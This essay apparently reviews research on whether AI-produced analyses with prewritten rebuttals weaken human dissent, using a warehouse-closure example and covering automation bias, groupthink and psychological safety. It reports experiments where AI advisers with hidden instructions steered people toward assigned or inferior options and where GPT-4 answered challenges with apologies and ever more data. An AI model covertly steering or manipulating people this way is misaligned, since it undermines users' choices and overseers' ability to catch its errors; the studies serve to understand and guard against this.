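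The last row of the table is the most relevant to a long list of rebuttals. When participants could see that the two verdicts agreed, they caught only a quarter of the AI's errors. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence of correctness. People apparently treated two outputs of one model as if they were independent. Twenty-five replies that all favor closure also come from one system, and may persuade a manager for the same reason. The result rests on only eight cars that the AI had misjudged, so the exact size of the drop is very uncertain.

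Even this drop did not reduce total accuracy, because the AI was right so often. If behavior changed in the same way at other levels of AI accuracy, showing the agreement would help when the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time and hurt when it was right less often. A firm seldom knows how often an AI's advice about closing warehouses is right.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment on people who had already formed an opinion, which puts them closer to a colleague with an objection. The experiment recorded whether participants switched from their first choice when the AI disagreed. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read text explanations switched in 76.7 percent of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. The text often changed their minds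 but barely helped them judge when to switch. Experience helped on average, since wrong advice misled 32.3 percent of experienced users and 40.2 percent of novices across all types of explanation. But bar-chart explanations misled experienced users 59 percent of the time, so the protection depends on the format.

### The number of claims and the look of a finished document

An experiment on live debate gives a possible reason why people respond so similarly to correct and incorrect text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' views on British policy questions through typed conversation. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than these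 debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

Most of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The difference is similar to that between an analyst who has time to answer five objections and a system that answers 25.

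Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a given listener. People might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be a mistake with AI rebuttals because a system can produce them for almost any plan.

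A manager reading a report differs from these listeners because a document doesn't adapt to the reader's replies, and a plan to close a warehouse raises factual questions that someone can check. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. Most of the effect faded, from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a firm that votes on the plan within a week of reading about it.

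Readers may also check a document less when it looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week. When Claude produced an output such as a document, an app or code, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. The largest drop, 5.2 points, was in pointing out missing context, the kind of problem that the flooded dock presents. These users gave Claude more detailed instructions about goals and format than other users did, so they were not passive in general.

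Anthropic offers the polish of the output as one of several possible explanations. People may ask for documents and apps when appearance matters more than facts, or they may check the work outside the conversation, such as by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The study also observed the people who had requested the work. A board member who receives the document later might be more critical because they had no part in shaping it, but they also have no record of the earlier drafts or the doubts that came up along the way.

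### Testing the rebuttals themselves

None of this evidence shows whether answering objections has any effect beyond adding more text. To find out, researchers could give each reader one of four versions of the same AI recommendation: the recommendation alone, with supporting evidence, with unanswered objections, or with objections and answers. The version with supporting evidence would need to match the version with answers in length and number of claims, because otherwise any difference between them might be due to the amount of content. As in a test on whole teams, some of the recommendations would have to be wrong.

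Readers who see objections answered in advance would probably accept both right and wrong recommendations somewhat more often than readers who see only the recommendation. Most of that difference would probably disappear if the comparison group read equally long supporting evidence instead. O'Keefe's correlation of 0.08 is consistent with only a small additional effect on average. Readers with relevant training might respond differently from the mostly lay participants in these experiments, and trials with working professionals could test this.

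The more important comparison would come after the reading, when a colleague raised a strong version of one objection the AI had answered and another it had not addressed. If readers of the rebuttals resisted only the first, the damage would be limited to objections the AI had at least considered. Resistance to both would mean that a long list of answers makes readers harder to correct even on matters the AI never examined. Inoculation research makes the second outcome plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with AI text.

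## Do professionals overrule an AI that argues its case well?

Organizations usually have a specialist check an important analysis and count on that person to reject a bad recommendation even when it reads well. In the closest test so far, trained data analysts sided with an AI agent on 86 percent of their choices, even though a coin flip had decided which option the agent would defend. Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't necessarily making mistakes. In other studies, professionals have resisted AI advice, sometimes more than they should have.

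### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of watching and checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s in research on aviation. In a 1999 experiment they ran with Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that flagged problems and some with only the instruments. The computer was usually right. When it failed to flag a problem, the students using it missed the problem more often than those with only the instruments (an error of omission). When it recommended a wrong action, many followed it even though reliable instruments contradicted it (an error of commission).

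A manager reading the warehouse analysis could make both errors. She makes the first if she never asks about water because none of the 25 replies mentions it, and the second if she accepts the mistaken reply about the site going out of service.

Other research found the opposite tendency, which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Their participants chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster, because they lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person after seeing mistakes.

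In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. The tasks included guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph and predicting the popularity of songs. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts as part of their job, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

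Whether people show algorithm aversion or appreciation therefore depends partly on whether they have seen the algorithm fail and whether they consider themselves experts. Dietvorst and his coauthors later found that people were also much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Two of these factors probably make people more willing to rely on an AI system that writes and defends an analysis. They seldom see it fail, because a wrong reply looks much like a right one. They can also edit whatever it produces. But the algorithms in these older experiments only supplied numbers or warnings. They could not give reasons or answer a professional who disagreed.

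### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Usage data seem to support this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. According to a classifier, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. But these figures cannot show how often people would have decided differently if the agent had recommended something else.

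Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this question in a randomized trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). Their 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a program or treatment changed. According to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the participants spent about an hour working with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend or end a farm advice service for its members. Its threshold was a productivity increase of about 3 to 4 percent, but it had not said how to measure productivity.

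The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could produce an estimate:

- They could measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare how farms changed after joining the service, a method called difference-in-differences, or compare farms directly and adjust for other differences between them.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the whole membership.
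- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more.

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. One choice could therefore decide whether the service passed the board's test.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each analyst and each choice, and another flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to take the assigned side, but also to remain honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

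The researchers had registered four quantities to estimate:

| What the analysts did | Effect of the agent's position | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the option the agent favored, across the four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Made the final recommendation the agent favored | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
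| Abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points are more informative than the 86 percent, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time by chance. If nobody picked an option merely to defy the agent, about 72 of every 100 choices depended on the coin. The other 28 would have been the same either way, and the agent happened to agree with half of them. So of the 86 choices on which analyst and agent agreed, only about 14 would have stayed the same if the agent had argued the other side. A board that treats the analyst's signature on these choices as a second opinion would get one about a sixth of the time.

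The result for analysts who had already taken a side is the most relevant to dissent. When the agent disagreed with them, 60 percent switched. The 53-point effect implies that only about 7 percent switched when it agreed. But these figures probably rest on few cases. Cornelißen reports that the agent stated its side first on 77 percent of the 200 choices, so the analyst went first on only about 46. Because the agent's side was decided by coin flip, it would have disagreed with the analyst on roughly half of those, and the 60 percent may describe only about two dozen decisions. Even if the true rate were 40 percent, an organization that relied on its analysts to keep to their own judgment would have reason to worry.

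The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Both the 17-point effect and the effect on recommending against one's own estimate could be due to chance. But the agent had already shaped the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

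For example, suppose the advice service raises the harvest per hectare by 6 percent, but farms have to spend 5 percent more. The harvest per unit of cost then rises by only about 1 percent. The service easily clears the board's threshold if an analyst accepts the agent's case for using harvest per hectare, but falls well short if the analyst accepts its case for using harvest per unit of cost. Either way, the analyst can write a recommendation that follows from their own numbers, and the agent doesn't need to argue for it.

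### How much the trial shows

Experts have little reason to object when both options are defensible. Someone with no strong view on how to weight farms might sensibly accept a competent assistant's suggestion. The trial therefore doesn't measure overreliance, which requires advice that is wrong. The analysts might have rejected a clearly mistaken argument, and the agent's instructions barred it from persisting with one against clear evidence.

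The analysts also knew the methods but not farming. A manager at the cooperative might have had firm opinions about whether cost or land was the scarcer resource. Just under a third of the analysts had two years' experience or less, and all of them worked on the same task with synthetic data. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing some results. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it calls for more caution about the smaller effects.

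Assigning the agent's positions by coin flip was also artificial. Without assigned positions, an agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Outside the laboratory, the model's defaults would determine its positions, which matters for organizations where many teams consult the same model.

The agent's arguments were also closer to one-sided advocacy than to preemptive rebuttal, because it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option." On 39 percent of the choices, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

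Rebuttals might have increased or reduced the agent's influence. To explain why harvest per hectare is better than harvest per unit of cost, the agent has to mention the second measure, and an analyst who would never have thought of it might then prefer it. An analyst who already preferred the second measure would read a rebuttal before objecting, and might be persuaded by it. The persuasion research suggests that rebuttals would have increased the agent's influence slightly on average, and at 72 points it had little room to rise. A trial on rebuttals would need to record whether people who learned of the alternative from the agent went on to defend it.

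### Reasons that change hands

When the researchers asked the analysts after the task to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most accurately remembered what they had decided, so forgetfulness does not explain why so few mentioned the agent.

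Cornelißen's German headline, that experts follow the agent without noticing, goes further than the evidence, because people asked to justify a method normally give their reasons without saying where they came from. An engineer who learned from a colleague why one alloy resists corrosion would give that reason and might not mention the colleague. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Turner (2026) concludes more modestly that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

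What the analysts' colleagues hear matters more for error correction than whether the analysts noticed. Suppose the warehouse firm's operations manager adopts the AI system's reply about the site going out of service. When the shift supervisor raises the flood, the manager tells him in her own words that the maintenance history shows no closures. To him, this sounds like the judgment of someone with twenty years in logistics. He might have questioned a printed reply from the AI system, but now he has to contradict his boss, and he cannot tell that her agreement adds almost nothing to what the system wrote. The trial did not test how colleagues respond, because the analysts worked alone.

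Analysts who had followed the agent on every choice were as sure of their recommendations as the rest, so their confidence would not have warned anyone either. If a board asked how certain they were, an analyst who had weighed both measures would give about the same answer as one who had taken the first measure offered.

### Fewer flaws, and what expertise protects against

However, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that in the same trial, 55 percent of the analyses done without AI had serious errors of method or coding, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

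The comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because analysts chose whether to use AI instead of being assigned at random. 新智元 reports that 61 analysts took part and that 11 of them chose to work without AI. If those 11 are the comparison group, as the percentages suggest, six of their 11 analyses were flawed, compared with three of the 50 done with AI. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but people who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or effort, so the gap may not reflect the effect of AI alone.

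Still, at least part of the improvement is probably real, since current agents are good at writing and checking statistical code. That would support the prediction that dissent becomes less necessary because AI-assisted analyses have fewer flaws to catch. The prediction would apply to coding errors and misused methods, which a reviewer can recognize as wrong. But as Cornelißen points out, a reviewer who only looks for mistakes will find nothing wrong with the choice of harvest per hectare, even if that choice determined the recommendation.

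The same distinction may explain why studies disagree about whether expertise protects people. In the Anthropic trial, experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, though they completed less of the test.

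Solutions to the hiring test could be invalid, so people with expertise had errors they could detect. In the cooperative's case, both options were sound, and knowing more statistics would not have told an analyst which to reject. Expertise may therefore protect an organization much better from an AI's mistakes than from its preferences between sound options. This is only a plausible reading, because the two studies had 20 and 50 participants and used different tasks.

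Even experts who want to check everything an AI produces can struggle with the volume. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, each instruction from a novice produced about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert produced about 12 actions and 3,200 words. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often, so the extra output was evidently useful. But an expert who gave ten such instructions in a morning would have 32,000 words to read, and would have to decide which parts to take on trust.

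### What happens when professionals push back

The agent in the Anthropic trial had instructions to give way to clear evidence, but models in ordinary use may respond differently to a challenge. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Steven Randazzo and colleagues examined how 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. They coded 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when consultants tried to check or dispute the model's answers. GPT-4 responded with more data, apologies and reassurance, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing."

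An AI's apology can be persuasive because it looks like a concession. A consultant who questions a growth rate might get an apology, a new calculation and a longer table, all supporting the original recommendation. She has won her point, but she now has more to check than before she asked. People would be suspicious of a human analyst who produced a new table within seconds of each question, but they expect that speed from a language model.

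A report with prewritten rebuttals should be easier to handle in one respect, because it doesn't get longer each time someone questions it. But if the manager can take the supervisor's objection back to the system, it will produce a 26th reply, and the consultants' experience suggests that this reply may be longer than the objection.

The study describes conversations but has no comparison group whose model answered challenges briefly, so it cannot show that the apologies and extra data made consultants accept more errors. Consultants may have given in because the model was right, or because they had a deadline. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and no known replication examines how professionals challenge a current model. Newer models might concede mistakes more cleanly, defend them with better evidence, or do both, depending on their instructions.

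An earlier experiment at the same firm estimated the causal effect of having access to AI, though not of how the AI replies to challenges. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave consultants a business case in which the spreadsheet seemed to favor one answer, while details in the interview notes pointed to another. About 84 percent of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those with GPT-4. Graders still gave the AI users' written recommendations higher marks on average.

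The professionals in this case had the decisive facts in front of them, but AI made them less likely to use those facts. A current model would probably read the interview notes correctly, so the 2023 error rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The higher marks are more worrying for an organization, because a senior colleague who judged the reports by how well they were argued could have preferred the worse advice. The same could happen today when the decisive fact, such as the flood, is missing from the files.

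### Advisers with a hidden aim

Both options were defensible, so the cooperative's analysts could not go badly wrong by following the agent. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which following the adviser led to a worse choice. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026.

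The 233 participants discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one of them to be the best. Some participants got a neutral adviser. Others got one with secret instructions to promote an inferior option. The instructions awarded the adviser 100 points if the user ended up preferring that option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best. A third group got an adviser with the same aim and a set of established influence tactics.

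The advisers with hidden aims made the odds that people preferred the inferior option about five to eight times as high. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Similarly, in the trials of written explanations, more persuasive wording did not increase reliance. A fluent adviser that consistently favors one option may already have most of the influence it can get.

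Participants' impressions of the advisers hardly helped them tell which ones to trust. In the financial scenarios, 97.5 percent called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8 and 78.9 percent said the same of the two with hidden aims. If a user thinks an adviser is equally likely to be the neutral one or the better liked of those two, finding it helpful should raise the probability that it is neutral from 50 percent to only 53. In the emotional scenarios, the corresponding figures were 87.2 and 86.5 percent, so finding an adviser helpful indicated almost nothing about whether it was neutral.

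Some participants did say, unprompted, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. The decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, were also hypothetical. The advisers had the user's personality profile and at least ten turns of conversation, which are advantages a report lacks. Because the participants were making personal choices, the experiment cannot show how many professionals would have been fooled on their own subject.

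A manager may also have told the firm's AI system to defend the closure against every objection, and the board may not know this. The board can find out by asking for the instructions, but it is unlikely to work this out from how helpful the analysis seemed.

### Professionals who trust AI too little

Several results point the other way. For example, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *The Leadership Quarterly*, found that supervisors trusted reports less when AI had been used. Managers who react this way might question an AI analysis more closely than the same analysis from a person, and might be more receptive to staff who disagree with it.

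That protection would depend on supervisors knowing that AI was used. Only 15 percent of the analysts in the Anthropic trial mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, and staff who expect a penalty for using AI have a reason to mention it even less. Trusting all AI-assisted reports less is also a crude defense. If a supervisor trusts each one 20 percent less, the accurate reports lose as much credibility as the mistaken ones, and the supervisor is no closer to finding the flood. Being more willing to check reports would help, but lower trust doesn't always lead to checking, since a busy reader can distrust a report and approve it anyway.

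Professionals sometimes overrule an AI when they would do better to defer to it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) discusses an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI tool performed better than two thirds of the radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They often overrode the tool when it was confident, and the article concludes that they didn't know when to defer to it and when to rely on their own expertise. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image.

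The radiologists saw predictions, while the cooperative's analysts worked with an agent that gave reasons and did the calculations. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that argument turns resistance into agreement. A radiologist has read thousands of scans and believes that each has a right answer. The analysts were choosing between sound options in an unfamiliar field, with an assistant that would do the work whichever they chose. An experiment could test the effect of argument by giving radiologists the same predictions with and without a well-argued case.

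### When deference is reasonable

For a question with two possible answers, one of them right, deference is easy to assess. Suppose that an AI system is right 85 percent of the time, that an analyst working alone is right 70 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

(0.85 × 0.30) / (0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70) = 0.255 / 0.360 = 0.71.

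The analyst should defer, and an organization that praised her for standing firm would reward mistakes. In general, the more accurate party is right in most disagreements. When only two answers are possible, this holds even if the parties' errors are related, although the exact probability changes.

But accuracy varies from question to question. The shift supervisor might be right 95 percent of the time about whether the loading dock is usable in spring. If the AI were still right 85 percent of the time, it would be right in only 23 percent of their disagreements (0.0425 / 0.185). Its real rate is surely lower, because its records leave out the flood. The supervisor should therefore insist on his view of the dock, but he could reasonably accept the AI's view of the lease. It would be a mistake for him to trust everything in the report equally.

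A good argument, like a full set of rebuttals, is weak evidence if the system can argue either side, as the agent in the Anthropic trial did. A professional who is changing her mind can ask whether she learned a new fact or only heard a better case for something she had already considered, since a new fact is a much better reason to change.

Accuracy doesn't settle questions that depend on what an organization wants. If the cooperative's analyst counts every farm equally, the result describes the typical member, whereas giving more weight to large producers describes the cooperative's total output. Neither is an error, but the second could lead the board to keep a service that helps a few big farms and does little for the rest. Deferring to the agent saves time without reducing accuracy, but it lets the agent's weighting determine whose interests count. The analyst isn't really entitled to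 make that decision either. It belongs to the board, which can make it only if someone tells the members there is a choice.

Professionals can also decline to answer until they know more, but AI advice may make that less likely. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or were shown it automatically. People with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as those without it, and were nearly twice as confident.

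Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments cannot show how much good advice would have helped. They matter for organizations because people who had AI advice said "I don't know" less often. A manager with no analysis might say that she doesn't know whether the remaining dock can handle twice the traffic, and someone would find out. Once a report has answered the question, she has less reason to admit that she doesn't know. When Marcoccia and colleagues raised the stakes by rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less and declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI.

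## Do groupthink and fear of speaking up get worse when the analysis looks complete?

Most experiments on AI advice study one person using one system, but a plan to close a warehouse is normally discussed in a meeting. Research on groupthink suggests that an analysis with every objection answered could end the discussion early, even among people who barely know one another. Research on speaking up suggests that such an analysis would silence people mainly by making objections seem pointless rather than dangerous. Experiments on teams with an AI member have mostly measured how people talk and whether they feel they belong, and rarely whether they disagree.

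### Janis's model

The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain how capable people could make disastrous decisions together. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis began with four American fiascos: the neglected defense of Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions he considered sound, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

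The theory is a causal chain, which Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Conditions: the group is highly cohesive, has little contact with outside experts, and lacks a methodical way to find and weigh information. Its leader pushes a solution, and its members are under stress and see little hope of finding a better one.
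2. Symptoms: members seek agreement above everything else. They feel invulnerable, rationalize together, stereotype outsiders and take their own morality for granted. Some censor themselves, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the others.
3. Consequences: the group considers few alternatives, searches poorly for information, neglects the risks of its favorite option and takes in facts selectively, so it decides badly.

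### Which parts survive

Groupthink theory became famous with little empirical testing. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and these rarely found the whole pattern. Some groups showed symptoms when only a few of the conditions were present, while others showed none even when most were. No study confirmed the full chain from conditions through symptoms to defective decision making.

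Cohesion is the first condition on the list, but in laboratory experiments, how much members liked one another had little effect on what the group did. Groups discussed less when researchers told them to limit their discussion or gave them a directive leader, but their decisions were not measurably worse.

Historical evidence supports the same conclusion. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) compared published accounts of ten government decisions with ideal types of group behavior. Their results matched Janis's classification of his seven cases. But when they estimated the causal links, faults of structure and procedure strongly predicted the drive for agreement, while cohesion and a stressful situation did not. Historians usually know how a decision turned out before they describe the people who made it, so these accounts may make the groups that failed look worse than they were.

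Even in Watergate, which Janis considered his best example of groupthink, Bertram Raven (1974) found little mutual attraction among Nixon's aides, though they were loyal to the president and strongly wanted to stay in the group. Janis replied that Raven had included too many people in the group, and that the inner circle of five had got on well enough when it made the crucial decisions.

The best laboratory evidence that cohesion contributes to groupthink comes from experiments that defined cohesion differently, as a shared group identity. Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and two colleagues (1992) gave some groups a shared identity and threatened some with an embarrassing failure. Groups with both made worse decisions, but they did better when the researchers gave them an excuse in advance for performing badly. The researchers concluded that such groups were trying to protect their image.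 A management team that has already told its board to expect a closure plan might also try to protect its image.

Ramon Aldag and Sally Riggs Fuller (1993) took a harsher view of the literature and proposed replacing groupthink theory with a general model of group problem solving. Robert Baron (2005), by contrast, argued that Janis had described the symptoms well but underestimated how common they are. Baron argued that they appear in ordinary groups whose members identify with the group, can see which view prevails, and lack confidence in their own judgment.

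Parts of the theory remain usable. Groups tend to end discussion early when a leader pushes a solution or the procedure is poor, and members sometimes keep their doubts to themselves. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) rated US decision-making in 19 international crises and found that decisions with more procedural defects had worse outcomes for US interests.

### How an analysis could have the same effects

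None of these effects requires a close-knit team. A manager, an accountant and a board member meeting for the first time could end the discussion early if their file recommends closing the warehouse and answers the obvious objections. As with a directive leader, the group would have a preferred solution in front of it before anyone had spoken. Going by the laboratory results, the group would probably discuss the plan less, but those experiments do not show that it would make a worse decision.

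The file also looks like the product of a good procedure. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead (1992) studied the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. The jury met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms, which they credited mostly to its methodical way of working. An AI system can likewise benefit a disorganized management team by giving it a method it lacked. But the jurors worked through the evidence themselves, whereas the managers may see only the result.

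If a researcher used Janis's list of defects to score the warehouse decision from its paperwork, the decision would look careful on nearly every item, because the file contains the objectives, an appraisal of the risks of closing and answers to 25 objections. Yet nobody at the meeting searched for information or considered subletting half a building. A good score, like a full set of rebuttals, is weaker evidence of careful deliberation when an AI system can produce it for almost any plan.

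Baron's conditions suggest how people might come to censor themselves. The analysis makes the prevailing view unmistakable. It can also lower the confidence of a reader such as the shift supervisor, who has to weigh his memory of the dock against 25 replies that cite the firm's records. Staff who also identify with the firm would then meet all three conditions.

Silence can have two different causes, though. Clark McCauley (1989) reexamined Janis's cases and distinguished compliance, in which members go along in public but disagree in private, from internalization, in which they are convinced. Of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, two involved compliance and four involved internalization. A persuasive analysis probably leads to internalization more often, judging by the data analysts who repeated their AI agent's arguments as their own reasons. Internalization is harder to repair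 because a manager who asks people privately can discover only the doubts they still have.

### Psychological safety

Researchers often use psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up in a team will not be punished, to explain why some teams voice doubts and others don't. Amy Edmondson's 1999 definition also covers other interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a question that might sound foolish. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and this behavior explained much of the link between psychological safety and performance.

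A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, covering 136 samples and more than 22,000 people, found that people who feel safer share more information and show more of the learning behavior that Edmondson described. Many of the underlying studies are surveys taken at a single time, so they cannot rule out that people feel safe because speaking up has gone well for them. That is probably partly true. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety builds gradually as members see the team welcome their contributions.

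A list of prepared replies might reduce psychological safety slightly. If the supervisor raises a point in front of the board and someone reads out reply 14, he will look unprepared. That is much less embarrassing in a team that is relaxed about foolish questions. But the list doesn't threaten his job or standing the way an angry boss would, and he may say nothing even if he feels perfectly safe.

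### Fear and futility

Researchers who study employee voice distinguish the fear of punishment from the belief that speaking up is futile. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) described organizations whose staff believe that raising problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. In a later study with Patricia Hewlin, they interviewed 40 employees, 85 percent of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with a boss. When asked why, about a quarter mentioned futility, and roughly as many mentioned retaliation.

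The two beliefs also seem to affect behavior differently. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) combined earlier studies with new ones and found that how often people spoke up was more closely related to whether they thought they had any impact, while how often they deliberately held something back was more closely related to psychological safety. A firm could therefore make its staff less afraid and still not hear much more from them.

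Preemptive rebuttals mainly make speaking up seem more futile. A printed reply suggests that the organization has already considered the objection and rejected it. Such replies also make the standard for raising an objection seem higher. Detert and Edmondson (2011) found that employees follow unwritten rules about speaking up, including that they need solid data or a solution first.

The supervisor could ask a chatbot to make his objection as polished as the replies, but this might backfire. In a study of 1,100 people, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman found that medium or heavy AI assistance made readers doubt a writer's sincerity, according to The News International's *Study reveals AI can silence employees, not just help them* (2026). The supervisor's main advantage is that he has stood on the flooded dock himself, and a memo that anyone could have generated might hide that experience.

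Managers who want more candor usually promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up, but that doesn't help someone who already feels safe and thinks the matter is closed. The News International also describes a study of 500 American workers by Enzhu Dong and colleagues, in which employees spoke up more when their organization listened. Improvements in AI technology had no such effect. Unlike a promise of safety, listening gives people a reason to think that speaking might change something.

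### When the supervisor speaks

A simple rule shows how the two beliefs combine. The supervisor speaks if

(chance of being right) × (chance of changing the decision) × (value of the change) > personal cost.

He is certain that the dock floods, but his objection is right only if the flooding is a real gap in the plan that head office hasn't already arranged for. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he is right, and a 0.3 chance of changing the decision if he is. He values the change at 100 and counts the effort, awkwardness and risk of speaking as a loss of 6. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, which is more than 6, so he speaks.

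Then he reads the analysis and lowers both chances to 0.2. The expected benefit falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, and he stays silent.

Because the chances multiply, lowering each by a third cuts the benefit by more than half. The personal downside of speaking up hasn't changed, so a survey of psychological safety before and after would show no change. A safer climate could still get him to speak, but only if it reduced that downside from 6 to less than 4. Part of the downside is the time it takes to write up the point and attend the meeting, which a kinder manager doesn't reduce.

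The firm would set a lower threshold for speaking up than the supervisor does. If it values the change as he does, a 0.2 chance of being right is worth 20 to it, surely more than the cost of sending someone to look at the dock. The supervisor discounts that 20 because he doubts anyone will act on what he says, and his manager can do far more than he can to reduce that doubt.

It is reasonable for him to lower his estimate of the chance that he is right if the analysis deals with his point. If it only appears to and he stays silent, the firm loses a good objection. The same rule can also lead him to speak. If the gap in the replies convinces him that head office doesn't know about the flood, he might raise his estimate to 0.6. Even with a 0.2 chance of changing the decision, the benefit is then 12, so he speaks.

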